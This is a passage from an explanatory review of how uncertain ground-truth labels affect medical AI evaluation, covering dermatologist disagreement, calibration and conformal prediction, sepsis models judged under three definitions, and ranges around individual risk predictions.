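| Drawn plausibilities, reliability 30 | 65% | 35% |
| Drawn plausibilities, reliability 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Each diagnosis is right in proportion to its votes | 44% | 56% |

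With a reliability of 3, the majority diagnosis for a disputed lesion ranks first in 75% of draws. With a reliability of 30, as if thirty readers had split in the same proportion, it ranks first in 97%. In the last row, a diagnosis with two of three votes has a two-thirds chance of being right, so model X's expected score is 0 + 2/3 + 2/3 out of 3 and model Y's is 1 + 1/3 + 1/3. Model X's actual score could be anywhere from 0 to 67% and model Y's anywhere from 33% to 100%, and Y would score higher five times in nine.

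### How often panels disagreed and how far accuracy moved

In the Google data, at a medium reliability, the most plausible condition was clearly uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases. Accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst of the 1,000 draws. The standard method gave no range, and its accuracy was typically higher than the average of the draws. The range across draws reflects only the uncertainty in the votes, so it leaves out any mistake that all the dermatologists share.

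Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy can miss a large minority opinion when a case has many readers. If 600 of 1,000 dermatologists chose hemangioma and 400 chose melanoma, nearly every draw would put hemangioma first, and the 400 votes for melanoma would have almost no effect on the score. The team therefore also checked whether a model's top three conditions matched the three most plausible ones. All four classifiers they tested did far worse on this measure, and their order changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk only partly resolved the disagreement, because many cases had votes in more than one group. This makes a model's accuracy on high-risk cases poorly defined, since it is unclear which cases are high-risk.

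Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, sorted cases by how much panels of three dermatologists agreed. In the larger of their two datasets, the panel was unanimous on 29.5% of the data, two of three agreed on another 29.5%, and all three differed on 40.7%. The patient counts beside these percentages imply a different split, with all three differing on about 22% of patients, so the exact share is unclear.

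On unanimous cases, the dermatologists' top-three accuracy was 91.5% and the AI's was 81.6%. On cases of complete disagreement, the dermatologists' accuracy was 61.6%, slightly below the AI's 63.0%. In the smaller dataset, however, the dermatologists kept an 11-point lead even on the most disputed cases.

Such a tie is not evidence that the AI has reached expert level. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the labels are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If a panel splits evenly between two diagnoses, either answer agrees with half the panel, whether it came from skill or a guess. A test set full of such cases shrinks the difference in scores between good and bad models.

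### Rankings when researchers keep the disagreement

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, adapted the AUROC to account for split votes among readers. An image that two of three readers call positive counts as two-thirds of a positive case and one-third of a negative one. They compared the adapted AUROC with the ordinary one for four image-recognition networks on nine tasks, three on skin lesions and six on chest X-rays.

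The soft scores were generally lower than the ordinary ones, and on several tasks they ranked a different network first. The soft and ordinary AUROC mostly rose and fell together across the networks. Their R² (where 1 is a perfect linear match) was 0.84 or more on seven tasks, 0.70 on another, and only 0.47 on one of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only four networks. Groups of students labeled the skin tasks, and they may disagree for different reasons than dermatologists do. When the team resampled the annotations, the soft scores ranked the networks more consistently than the ordinary ones did, which is probably the better argument for using them.

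Soft scores require each dermatologist's individual opinion, which public datasets often lack. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with single dermatologists on a public collection of patients' own photographs. Three dermatologists had reviewed each of the 318 cases in its starting sample, but the public release merges their diagnoses into one list without attribution. The researchers had to reconstruct the three opinions from the confidence ratings. Each dermatologist had listed diagnoses in descending order of confidence, so a rise in confidence marks the start of the next dermatologist's list. This method misses the boundary when the next dermatologist's first rating is no higher than the previous one's last. Lionetti and colleagues ask dataset creators to publish the raw annotations.

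### Why majority votes make a model overconfident

Disputed labels also distort a model's confidence estimates. Researchers usually correct these estimates by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Researchers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labeled cases.

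Suppose that for each of 100 lesions, 70% of dermatologists would diagnose melanoma and 30% a nevus. With enough readers, the majority label is melanoma for all 100. A model that gives each lesion a 70% probability of melanoma matches expert opinion exactly, but it looks underconfident because its top diagnosis matches the majority label every time. Temperature scaling on these labels then pushes its confidence toward 100%, although 30% of dermatologists would still disagree.

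Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated data in which one of three groups of cases had this 70/30 split. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. Correcting the model's confidence with temperature scaling reduced the error from 3.3% to 1.1% when they used the majority labels, but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% when they drew labels in proportion to expert opinion.

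To correct this, the team fits the correction to the whole distribution of votes. If researchers have kept only individual votes, one randomly chosen vote per case is enough. Over 100 lesions that 70% of dermatologists call melanoma and 30% call nevus, the random votes would include about 70 for melanoma and 30 for nevus, a split that majority labels discard. If a dataset has only majority labels, the team moves a little of each label's probability to the other conditions, based on the model's average uncertainty.

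The table gives two networks' calibration error, measured against the distribution of votes, on ISIC 2019, a set of about 25,000 skin images covering eight conditions.

| Correction | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 21.3% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Temperature fitted to one random vote per image | 10.1% | 7.5% |
| More flexible correction fitted to all the votes | 8.4% | 6.3% |
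| Temperature fitted to softened majority labels | 9.3% | 15.5% |

Majority labels helped on these images, but they left far more error than labels from a single random vote per image. Softened labels worked well for one network but barely at all for the other, whose uncertainty poorly predicted disagreement between readers.

However, these votes came from simulated annotators, not dermatologists. Tao and colleagues generated nine per image from a table of how often doctors confuse each pair of conditions, with an average agreement of 75%. The chance of each vote depends only on the image's recorded diagnosis, so an obvious melanoma is as likely as a borderline one to be labelled a nevus. The experiment therefore shows that the corrections can recover disagreement that the researchers built in. Tao and colleagues caution against relying on the absolute figures. The result does hold for real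 people on the easier task of labelling small everyday photographs. In a set with about 51 human labels per photograph, using one random vote per image cut one network's error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

### Prediction sets from sampled labels

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. For a diagnosis, it returns every condition whose probability, according to the model, is at least a certain threshold. To set the threshold for 90% coverage using 99 past cases, researchers list the probabilities the model gave to the recorded labels and take the tenth smallest.

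Majority voting labels every one of the 70/30 lesions melanoma. If a model gives melanoma 70% and nevus 30%, its probability for the recorded label is 70% on all 99 calibration lesions, so the threshold is 70% and each set contains only melanoma. The sets always contain the majority label, but they contain a randomly chosen dermatologist's diagnosis only 70% of the time.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) instead draw the label for each past case at random, in proportion to expert opinion. About 30 of the 99 labels would then be nevus, and the tenth smallest probability would be 30%, so each set would contain both diagnoses. On the Google skin data, sets calibrated to majority labels for 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when measured against expert opinion, and calibrating to the sampled labels closed the gap.

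With one drawn label per case, the usual guarantee holds, but the result depends on which labels are drawn. Drawing ten labels per case makes the result more stable. However, the ten labels belong to the same patient, so they do not count as ten new cases, and the proof then allows twice the intended rate of misses. A coverage target of 90% guarantees only 80%, and a target of 72% only 44%. In the team's simulations, actual coverage stayed close to the target. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a different calculation that keeps the full guarantee with several labels per case.

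As with any conformal range, the guarantee applies to the experts' labels, not the true condition. Stutz and colleagues call this the best one can hope for.

### Real ambiguity or reader error

A lesion either is a melanoma or is not, and a dissenting dermatologist may be wrong, but all these methods treat a split vote as information about the lesion. Suppose each dermatologist is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and melanoma and nevus are equally likely beforehand. If eight of ten dermatologists say melanoma, the probability of melanoma is 99.98%. A model calibrated to the votes would give 80%, so the majority vote would be the better label.

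Stutz and colleagues discussed the most uncertain cases in their data with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to the cases themselves, for example to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to readers' mistakes. This is weak evidence, because the exercise was informal and involved only two people. The team also points out that raising the reliability did not make the diagnosis more certain for at least 250 cases. That is less persuasive, because an evenly split vote stays evenly split when it is counted ten times, whatever caused the split.

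*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined magnified skin images that both neural networks and expert dermatologists consistently misclassified. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the dermatologists was 0.28 on these images and 0.46 on a control set. The shared failures suggest that the images themselves are difficult, and they undermine the assumption of independent errors behind the 99.98%. The researchers found that image quality explained part of the difficulty, so better photographs would remove some of the ambiguity.

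The votes alone cannot distinguish reader error from real ambiguity. The distinction matters little when scoring a model on panels of three, because a two-to-one split leaves the diagnosis uncertain either way. Under the assumptions above, the majority would be right 80% of the time. The distinction matters much more for a model's stated confidence and for large panels, where near certainty would be justified only if the disagreement came from reader error.

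A biopsy would settle some of these cases, but pathologists also disagree about biopsies. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel of pathologists agreed completely on 424 of 792 cases of suspected melanoma or related growths. They agreed completely on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas, which are at the early stage when a correct diagnosis is most useful.

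## One sepsis model judged by three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis has no test comparable to the biopsy of a suspicious mole, and researchers test sepsis models on hundreds of thousands of hospital visits, too many for a panel to review individually. So they write a rule that a computer can apply to hospital records and count every patient who meets it as a case. Three such rules are in common use in the United States, and they identify different patients.

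### Three rules for finding sepsis in hospital records

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response of the body to infection. No clinical measurement captures a dysregulated response, so the task force of 19 specialists judged practical criteria partly by how well each predicted death or a long stay in intensive care among 148,907 patients with suspected infection. This is sensible without a definitive test, but a good predictor of death can still be a poor detector of sepsis, because people with an infection and long-standing kidney disease also die more often. Newer blood tests of the immune response are not definitive either. The one in *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making*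 reports bands with likelihood ratios, which raise or lower the probability of sepsis without confirming it.

The task force's criteria are called Sepsis-3. The other two definitions come from US agencies. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services wrote SEP-1 to measure the quality of hospital care, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is. The SEP-1 criteria below follow the official measure, as *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* describes it. The start times come from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

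| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | A culture and antibiotics | A clinician's record of suspected infection, plus two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse | A blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics |
| Organ dysfunction | A rise of 2 points on the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 | New organ dysfunction within six hours of the other criteria | A ventilator, drugs that raise blood pressure, or a large change in creatinine, bilirubin or platelets |
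| Start of sepsis | Culture or antibiotics, whichever came first | Signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction both present | Culture, antibiotics or organ dysfunction, whichever came first |

In Dutta and colleagues' data, the median time from arrival to the start of sepsis was 1.7 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 under SEP-1, although each median is for a partly different group of patients.

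*Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (2025) applied two of the rules to 96,992 emergency patients. Of the 10,175 who met Sepsis-3, only 52.2% also met the Adult Sepsis Event. The rest were more likely to have chronic kidney, liver or clotting disorders, which can raise the SOFA score without any infection. The researchers trained one model on each set of labels, and each model reached an AUROC of 0.88 against its own labels. These scores therefore don't show which rule is closer to real sepsis.

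Latent class analysis can estimate the accuracy of three imperfect tests, and three definitions of sepsis applied to the same patients resemble such tests. But the definitions use much of the same information, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. All three also count a patient as free of sepsis if no clinician suspected the patient's infection, because there is then no culture, antibiotic treatment or record of suspicion. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge this problem in their own Sepsis-3 labels. They describe physicians' review of the records as the criterion standard, but reviewers also cannot see what was never recorded.

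### The same scores against each rule

Epic Systems sells hospitals electronic health record software and a sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues call perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Version 2 of the model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medications and other records. The Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston trained their own copy on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition to label cases.

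The team then tested the model from March to August 2024 without showing its scores to clinicians, so the scores could not affect care. The test covered 198,494 encounters, from brief emergency visits to long admissions. For each encounter, the team used only the highest score before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, before discharge.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
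| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) |
| Precision-recall area (95% interval) | 0.24 (0.23–0.25) | 0.16 (0.15–0.17) | 0.11 (0.11–0.12) |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Median warning before the start of sepsis | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and the precision-recall area summarizes it over all alert thresholds. A model that guessed at random would have an area about equal to the incidence, which is 0.03 for Sepsis-3. The calibration error treats the model's score as a probability of sepsis.

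The AUROC intervals extend at most about 0.01 either side of the estimate, while the AUROCs for the three definitions differ by up to 0.09. The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the study's own encounters, allowing repeats, and recalculating the AUROC to see how much it varies. Each interval is based on a single definition of sepsis, so it measures only sampling error. Another 200,000 encounters would narrow the intervals further but leave the gap between definitions roughly the same.

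The range 0.85 to 0.94 is a better summary of how well the model detects sepsis than 0.89 to 0.90. Even the wider range has no known coverage, because the three definitions are not a random sample of possible definitions and could all err in the same direction.

Zhang, Kirchler and Wang (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*. They pooled 98 models from 36 studies, some of which predicted septic shock or death rather than the onset of sepsis. The average AUROC was 0.87, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.88, but individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.98. The team estimated that chance accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation between results. Models judged against billing codes averaged 0.93.

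### Why the best definition depends on the metric

Dutta and colleagues write in their abstract that performance was highest for Sepsis-3. That is true of precision and calibration, but the model had its best AUROC and longest warning under SEP-1, even though the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3.

Much of the disagreement comes from how many patients each definition counts as having sepsis. At a score of 9, the team's best-balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model flags 82% of patients with sepsis and 19% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 29 have sepsis under Sepsis-3. The model flags 24 of them and about 187 others, so its precision, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, is 11%. If only 12 in 1,000 had sepsis, as under SEP-1, a model that separated patients equally well would flag 10 of them and 191 others. Its precision would fall to 5%, but its AUROC would not change.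 Random guessing gives a precision-recall area equal to the incidence, and the model's area is about 13 times that level under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under the Adult Sepsis Event.

The calibration figures probably depend on incidence too. If the score overstates the risk at every level, the calibration error equals the average score minus the incidence. Incidence plus calibration error is about 8 out of 100 for each definition (2.9 + 5, 1.2 + 7 and 2.0 + 6), as expected if almost the same scores were compared with different incidences. Epic's score is not meant as a probability, and it does badly as one. Under Sepsis-3, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.05 for Epic's score.

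The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only six of those 135,163 patients met the Adult Sepsis Event. A model can fairly easily score these patients lower than someone seriously ill. Among the 43,247 people admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.84 for SEP-1, 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event. The order is the same as before, but the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC grows from 0.09 to 0.15.

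### Predictions that follow the clinician

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model reads the orders and raises its score at 2:15. At 3:00 a laboratory result completes the criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before 3:00 credits the model with 45 minutes of warning, although the doctor had acted before the score rose, a problem researchers call label leakage.

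The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, so an order could inflate its score. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* describes this inflation as "of an unknown magnitude". Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on that version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They counted patients as septic if the patients met either US agency's rule. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

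| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. Leakage explains only part of the drop, because earlier predictions also use less data. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15 over the same step and the simple model's by 0.09, so perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's drop came from its reliance on orders.

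Version 2 does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met Sepsis-3. The AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only the time before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. But the scores were already triggering alerts at these hospitals. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 counts as evidence of infection, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, but version 1 had also been triggering alerts, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect shared by both versions' alerts.

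The silent test in Boston avoids that problem, but its results are less clear. Removing predictions made after blood culture or antibiotic orders had no effect on the AUROC for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and reduced it slightly for SEP-1. Removing those made after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, cut the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 and raised the precision-recall area from 0.24 to 0.38. The most likely explanation is that this analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate test ordered. Sepsis would be more common in that group, which raises precision, and patients without sepsis would look more like those with it, which lowers the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance was not significantly worse before clinical recognition, but that holds only if a lactate order does not count as recognition.

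Doctors also differ in when they recognize sepsis. *Physician Variation in Early Sepsis Management* found large differences in how quickly emergency physicians gave antibiotics. A model would appear to give more warning in a hospital with slower doctors, even if its scores were the same.

### When clinicians would have started treatment

Even a model that perfectly predicts when a patient will meet Sepsis-3 could recommend treatment hours after a clinician would have started it. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) wrote case descriptions from eight real sepsis patients and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centers when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

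The survey covers only eight cases, all of them patients with sepsis, so it does not show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated just as early. The 3.4 hours of warning in Boston and these 7.0 hours are also not directly comparable, because start times differ even between studies that use Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues set the start time at the first culture or antibiotic, whereas Wong and colleagues set it when the patient first meets all the criteria. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, small changes to the onset rule and its time window left between 737 and 1,861 intensive care admissions for training a model.

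### Comparing two models fairly

Published scores for different models are rarely comparable. Version 1 of Epic's model has scored 0.63 against a SEP-1-based definition, 0.77 against Sepsis-3 and 0.83 against billing codes, each in a different study. A reader who compared that 0.83 with version 2's 0.82 at the University of Michigan might conclude that the new version was no improvement.

To compare two models fairly, researchers should run both on the same encounters, with the same definition, start time and cutoff for clinician action. They can then bootstrap the difference between the models' scores, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores and its effect on the difference largely cancels out. They should repeat the comparison under each definition. A lead of 0.02 under all three is more convincing than a lead of 0.05 under only one, particularly if one of the models was trained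 on that definition.

Wong and colleagues came close to this design. They ran both versions of Epic's model on the same patients and found that version 2 was better at all four health systems, where version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 was still better when they counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. But they used only the Sepsis-3 definition, and only version 2 was trained on each hospital's own records.

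Both models also need the same rules about missing scores. Epic advises against using version 2's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the team left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. The team excluded them for version 1 too, which keeps the comparison even but makes both models look more useful than they would be for everyone who arrives with sepsis.

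The unit of scoring has to match as well. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analyzed 31,951 hospitalizations in two ways. When they used each patient's highest score, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method doesn't count a false alarm on Monday if the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday, although a nurse would still have had to respond to it.

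The drop is sometimes smaller. In Boston, the AUROC for individual predictions of Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.84. Tuttle and colleagues used a version of the model without local training and a simplified organ score based on three bedside signs. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

If the ranking of two models changes with the definition, hospitals have to choose the definition that suits their purpose. The Adult Sepsis Event is a reasonable choice for estimating how common sepsis is, and its four-day antibiotic rule does no harm there because cases are counted afterward. An alert meant to prompt antibiotics needs a label closer to when treatment should begin. Weissman and colleagues argue for training models on outcomes that match bedside decisions.

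## Ranges around one patient's predicted risk

Doctors may disagree about whether a patient had sepsis, but they can usually agree on whether someone had a heart attack. The patient's risk beforehand, however, cannot be measured. If a doctor estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack at 12%, neither a heart attack nor its absence will show whether 12% was right.

### What one person's risk could mean

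A predicted risk of 12% is usually taken to mean that about 12 of every 100 people with the same predictor values would have a heart attack. But each person belongs to many groups, and the frequency differs between them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this in 1949 as the problem of the reference class. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude from this problem that truly individual risks do not exist.

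The table illustrates the problem using 4,000 invented people, 1,000 in each row, followed for ten years. One model uses only smoking, another only blood pressure, and a third both.

| Group | Heart attacks per 1,000 | Smoking model | Blood pressure model | Model with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsmoker, normal blood pressure | 40 | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| Smoker, normal blood pressure | 100 | 18% | 7% | 10% |
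| Nonsmoker, high blood pressure | 120 | 8% | 19% | 12% |
| Smoker, high blood pressure | 260 | 18% | 19% | 26% |

All three models are perfectly calibrated. For example, the smoking model gives 2,000 smokers a risk of 18%, and 360 of them have heart attacks. Yet a smoker with normal blood pressure has a risk of 18% under the smoking model and 7% under another, and only the first meets the 10% threshold at which English guidelines recommend statins. The third model gives 10%, but adding family history would split smokers with normal blood pressure into groups with different risks.

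When two models disagree this much, data can show that at least one of them is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose finding a large group on which the models differ, measuring how often the event happened in that group, and correcting a model whose predictions don't match. Suppose an analyst applies this to the smoking and blood pressure models until they agree within 5 percentage points. The smoking model is further off for smokers with normal blood pressure, so the analyst lowers its prediction for them from 18% to 10%. The blood pressure model is further off for nonsmokers with high blood pressure, so the analyst lowers its prediction for them from 19% to 12%. The two models now differ by at most 4 points for anyone, so the process stops. But they still predict 18% and 19% for smokers with high blood pressure, 26% of whom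 had heart attacks.

Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees that models' predictions agree, but not that they are correct. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which half the days, chosen at random in advance, are certain to be wet and the rest certain to be dry. No record of past weather could distinguish the two. Similarly, a patient's true risk cannot be determined from outcomes alone.

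*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. That is reasonable advice for a committee writing a guideline, but it doesn't much help the smoker with normal blood pressure, because someone still has to decide which groups matter.

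### Rival versions of a heart risk calculator

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found similar disagreement between realistic models. They used the records of 3.8 million patients to build several versions of QRISK, the calculator that English family doctors use to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk. The first version used the same predictors as QRISK2, and later versions added other illnesses, the calendar year and the region. The final version also filled in missing measurements differently.

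The versions performed almost equally well on standard measures. Their C-index, a counterpart of the AUROC for events over time, was between 0.86 and 0.87. But among women with a 9 to 10% risk under the first version, the middle 95% of risks under the final version ran from 4.4 to 16.3%. For men, the range was 4.6 to 15.8%. Pate and colleagues estimated that the choice of version could change whether 3.8 million people qualified for a statin.

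The calendar year made the most difference. Cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year, or roughly a third over ten years, so a model that pools all the years tends to overstate the risk of recent patients. A model that accounts for calendar year can correct this, so the 4.4 to 16.3% range is partly due to leaving it out.

### Refitting the model many times

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, note that most models give only a point estimate, a single best guess. Developers usually publish an equation, a website or an app that calculates it. To let others calculate a range, they would also have to release the original data, many refitted copies of the model, or a table showing how precisely they had estimated its weights. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* suggests that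 models give only a point estimate partly because one good estimate is easiest to use at the bedside.

Some tools give a range. CRASH, a calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7 to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for the same injury, gives no interval.

The most general way to get a range is bootstrapping, the resampling method that Dutta and colleagues used for their sepsis scores. It works as follows for one patient's risk.

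1. Draw a new sample of the same size, with repeats, from the patients used to develop the model.
2. Build the model again from this sample, including any step that selects predictors.
3. Apply the new model to the patient and record the risk.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded risks.

Riley and colleagues did this 10,000 times for two models that estimate the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Both used eight candidate predictors and data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatment. One model used all 40,830 participants, of whom 2,851 died, and the other used a random 500, of whom 35 died. The model based on 500 participants estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 58%.

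With 35 deaths and eight predictors, there are only about four deaths per predictor, so a few more or fewer deaths among, say, people with low blood pressure can considerably change the weight the model gives to blood pressure. The patient's predicted risk combines the errors in all the weights, and these errors matter more for a patient whose values are far from average. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so the full dataset, which is 82 times larger, should give ranges about nine times narrower on the model's log-odds scale. If the estimate stayed at 24%, the range would shrink to roughly 21 to 27%.

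### Calculating the range from a formula

For logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can calculate the range without refitting anything. The model adds up weighted predictor values to get the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the risk. In *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the variance of a patient's log-odds as

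variance = *x* **I**⁻¹ *x*′ / *n*

Here *x* is the list of the patient's predictor values (with a 1 in front for the model's constant), *n* is the number of people used to develop the model, and **I** is Fisher's unit information matrix, which measures how much an average participant helps to determine the model's weights. The matrix depends only on the mix of patients and on how risk varies with the predictors. Because *n* is separate, researchers can assume a plausible model and see how wide the ranges would be before collecting data.

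Their example is a model of the two-year risk of a foot ulcer in people with diabetes:

log-odds = −3.81 + 1.11 × (numb foot) + 0.70 × (missing foot pulse) + 1.95 × (previous ulcer or amputation)

A person with all three signs has log-odds of −0.05, which is a risk of 49%. For this person *x* **I**⁻¹ *x*′ is about 90. With 453 participants, the recommended minimum for this model under a standard calculation, the variance is 90 / 453 = 0.20 and the standard error is 0.45. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from −0.93 to 0.83 in log-odds, or 28 to 70% in risk. The table shows the same calculation for four of the eight possible combinations of signs.

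| Signs present | Share of people | Estimated risk | Range with 453 people | Range with 9,126 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2% | 1–4% | 2–3% |
| Numb foot only | 12% | 6% | 3–13% | 5–7% |
| Previous ulcer or amputation only | 2% | 13% | 5–30% | 11–16% |
| All three | 2% | 49% | 28–70% | 44–54% |

(The paper's text describes the 49% group as having normal feeling in the foot, but its own equation gives that combination a risk of 24%.)

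The range for people with all three signs is 42 percentage points wide, compared with three for people with none. This is partly because few people have all three signs, and partly because a given change in log-odds moves a risk near 50% much further than a risk near 2%. In log-odds, the range for people with all three signs is only about a quarter wider.

The standard calculation behind the 453 is designed to give an accurate average risk and limit overfitting, which is when a model fits the quirks of its own sample. It is not designed to give precise estimates for individuals. Riley and colleagues calculate that the study would need 9,126 people to keep every range within 10 points.

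A sample that is adequate on average may also give imprecise estimates for some groups. For a kidney injury model based on 795 intensive care patients, the same researchers expected the 95% intervals to average 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients.

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models, asks researchers to justify their sample size, and Riley and colleagues say many studies do not. A study of 453 people could justify its size with the standard calculation and still produce the 42-point range. *Effective sample size* (2023) observed that the TRIPOD guideline named no explicit measure of uncertainty for individual predictions and proposed one, the number of patients similar to the individual who would give an equally precise estimate. For the person with all three signs, that number is about 20 when the sample is 453.

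### What the range leaves out

Bootstrapping and the formula measure only sampling error and assume that everything else about the study would stay the same. Barreñada and colleagues tested how much that assumption matters, using models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining measurements or handling missing data, and three hospitals as sources of patients. They trained models on 100 random samples for each of the 594 combinations, then applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

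The table shows the average width of the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's estimated risks. The decision in the last two rows is whether to recommend surgery at a risk threshold of 10%.

| | 400 training patients | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width when only the sample varied | 22 points | 10 | 4 |
| Width when everything varied | 46 points | 41 | 39 |
| Models against the majority decision, only the sample varied | 6% | 2% | 1% |
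| Models against the majority decision, everything varied | 12% | 11% | 11% |

A study with 10,000 patients could therefore report a range of 4 points when reasonable researchers making other choices would have got answers spanning 39 points. The average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so a user would see little sign of this disagreement in the usual scores.

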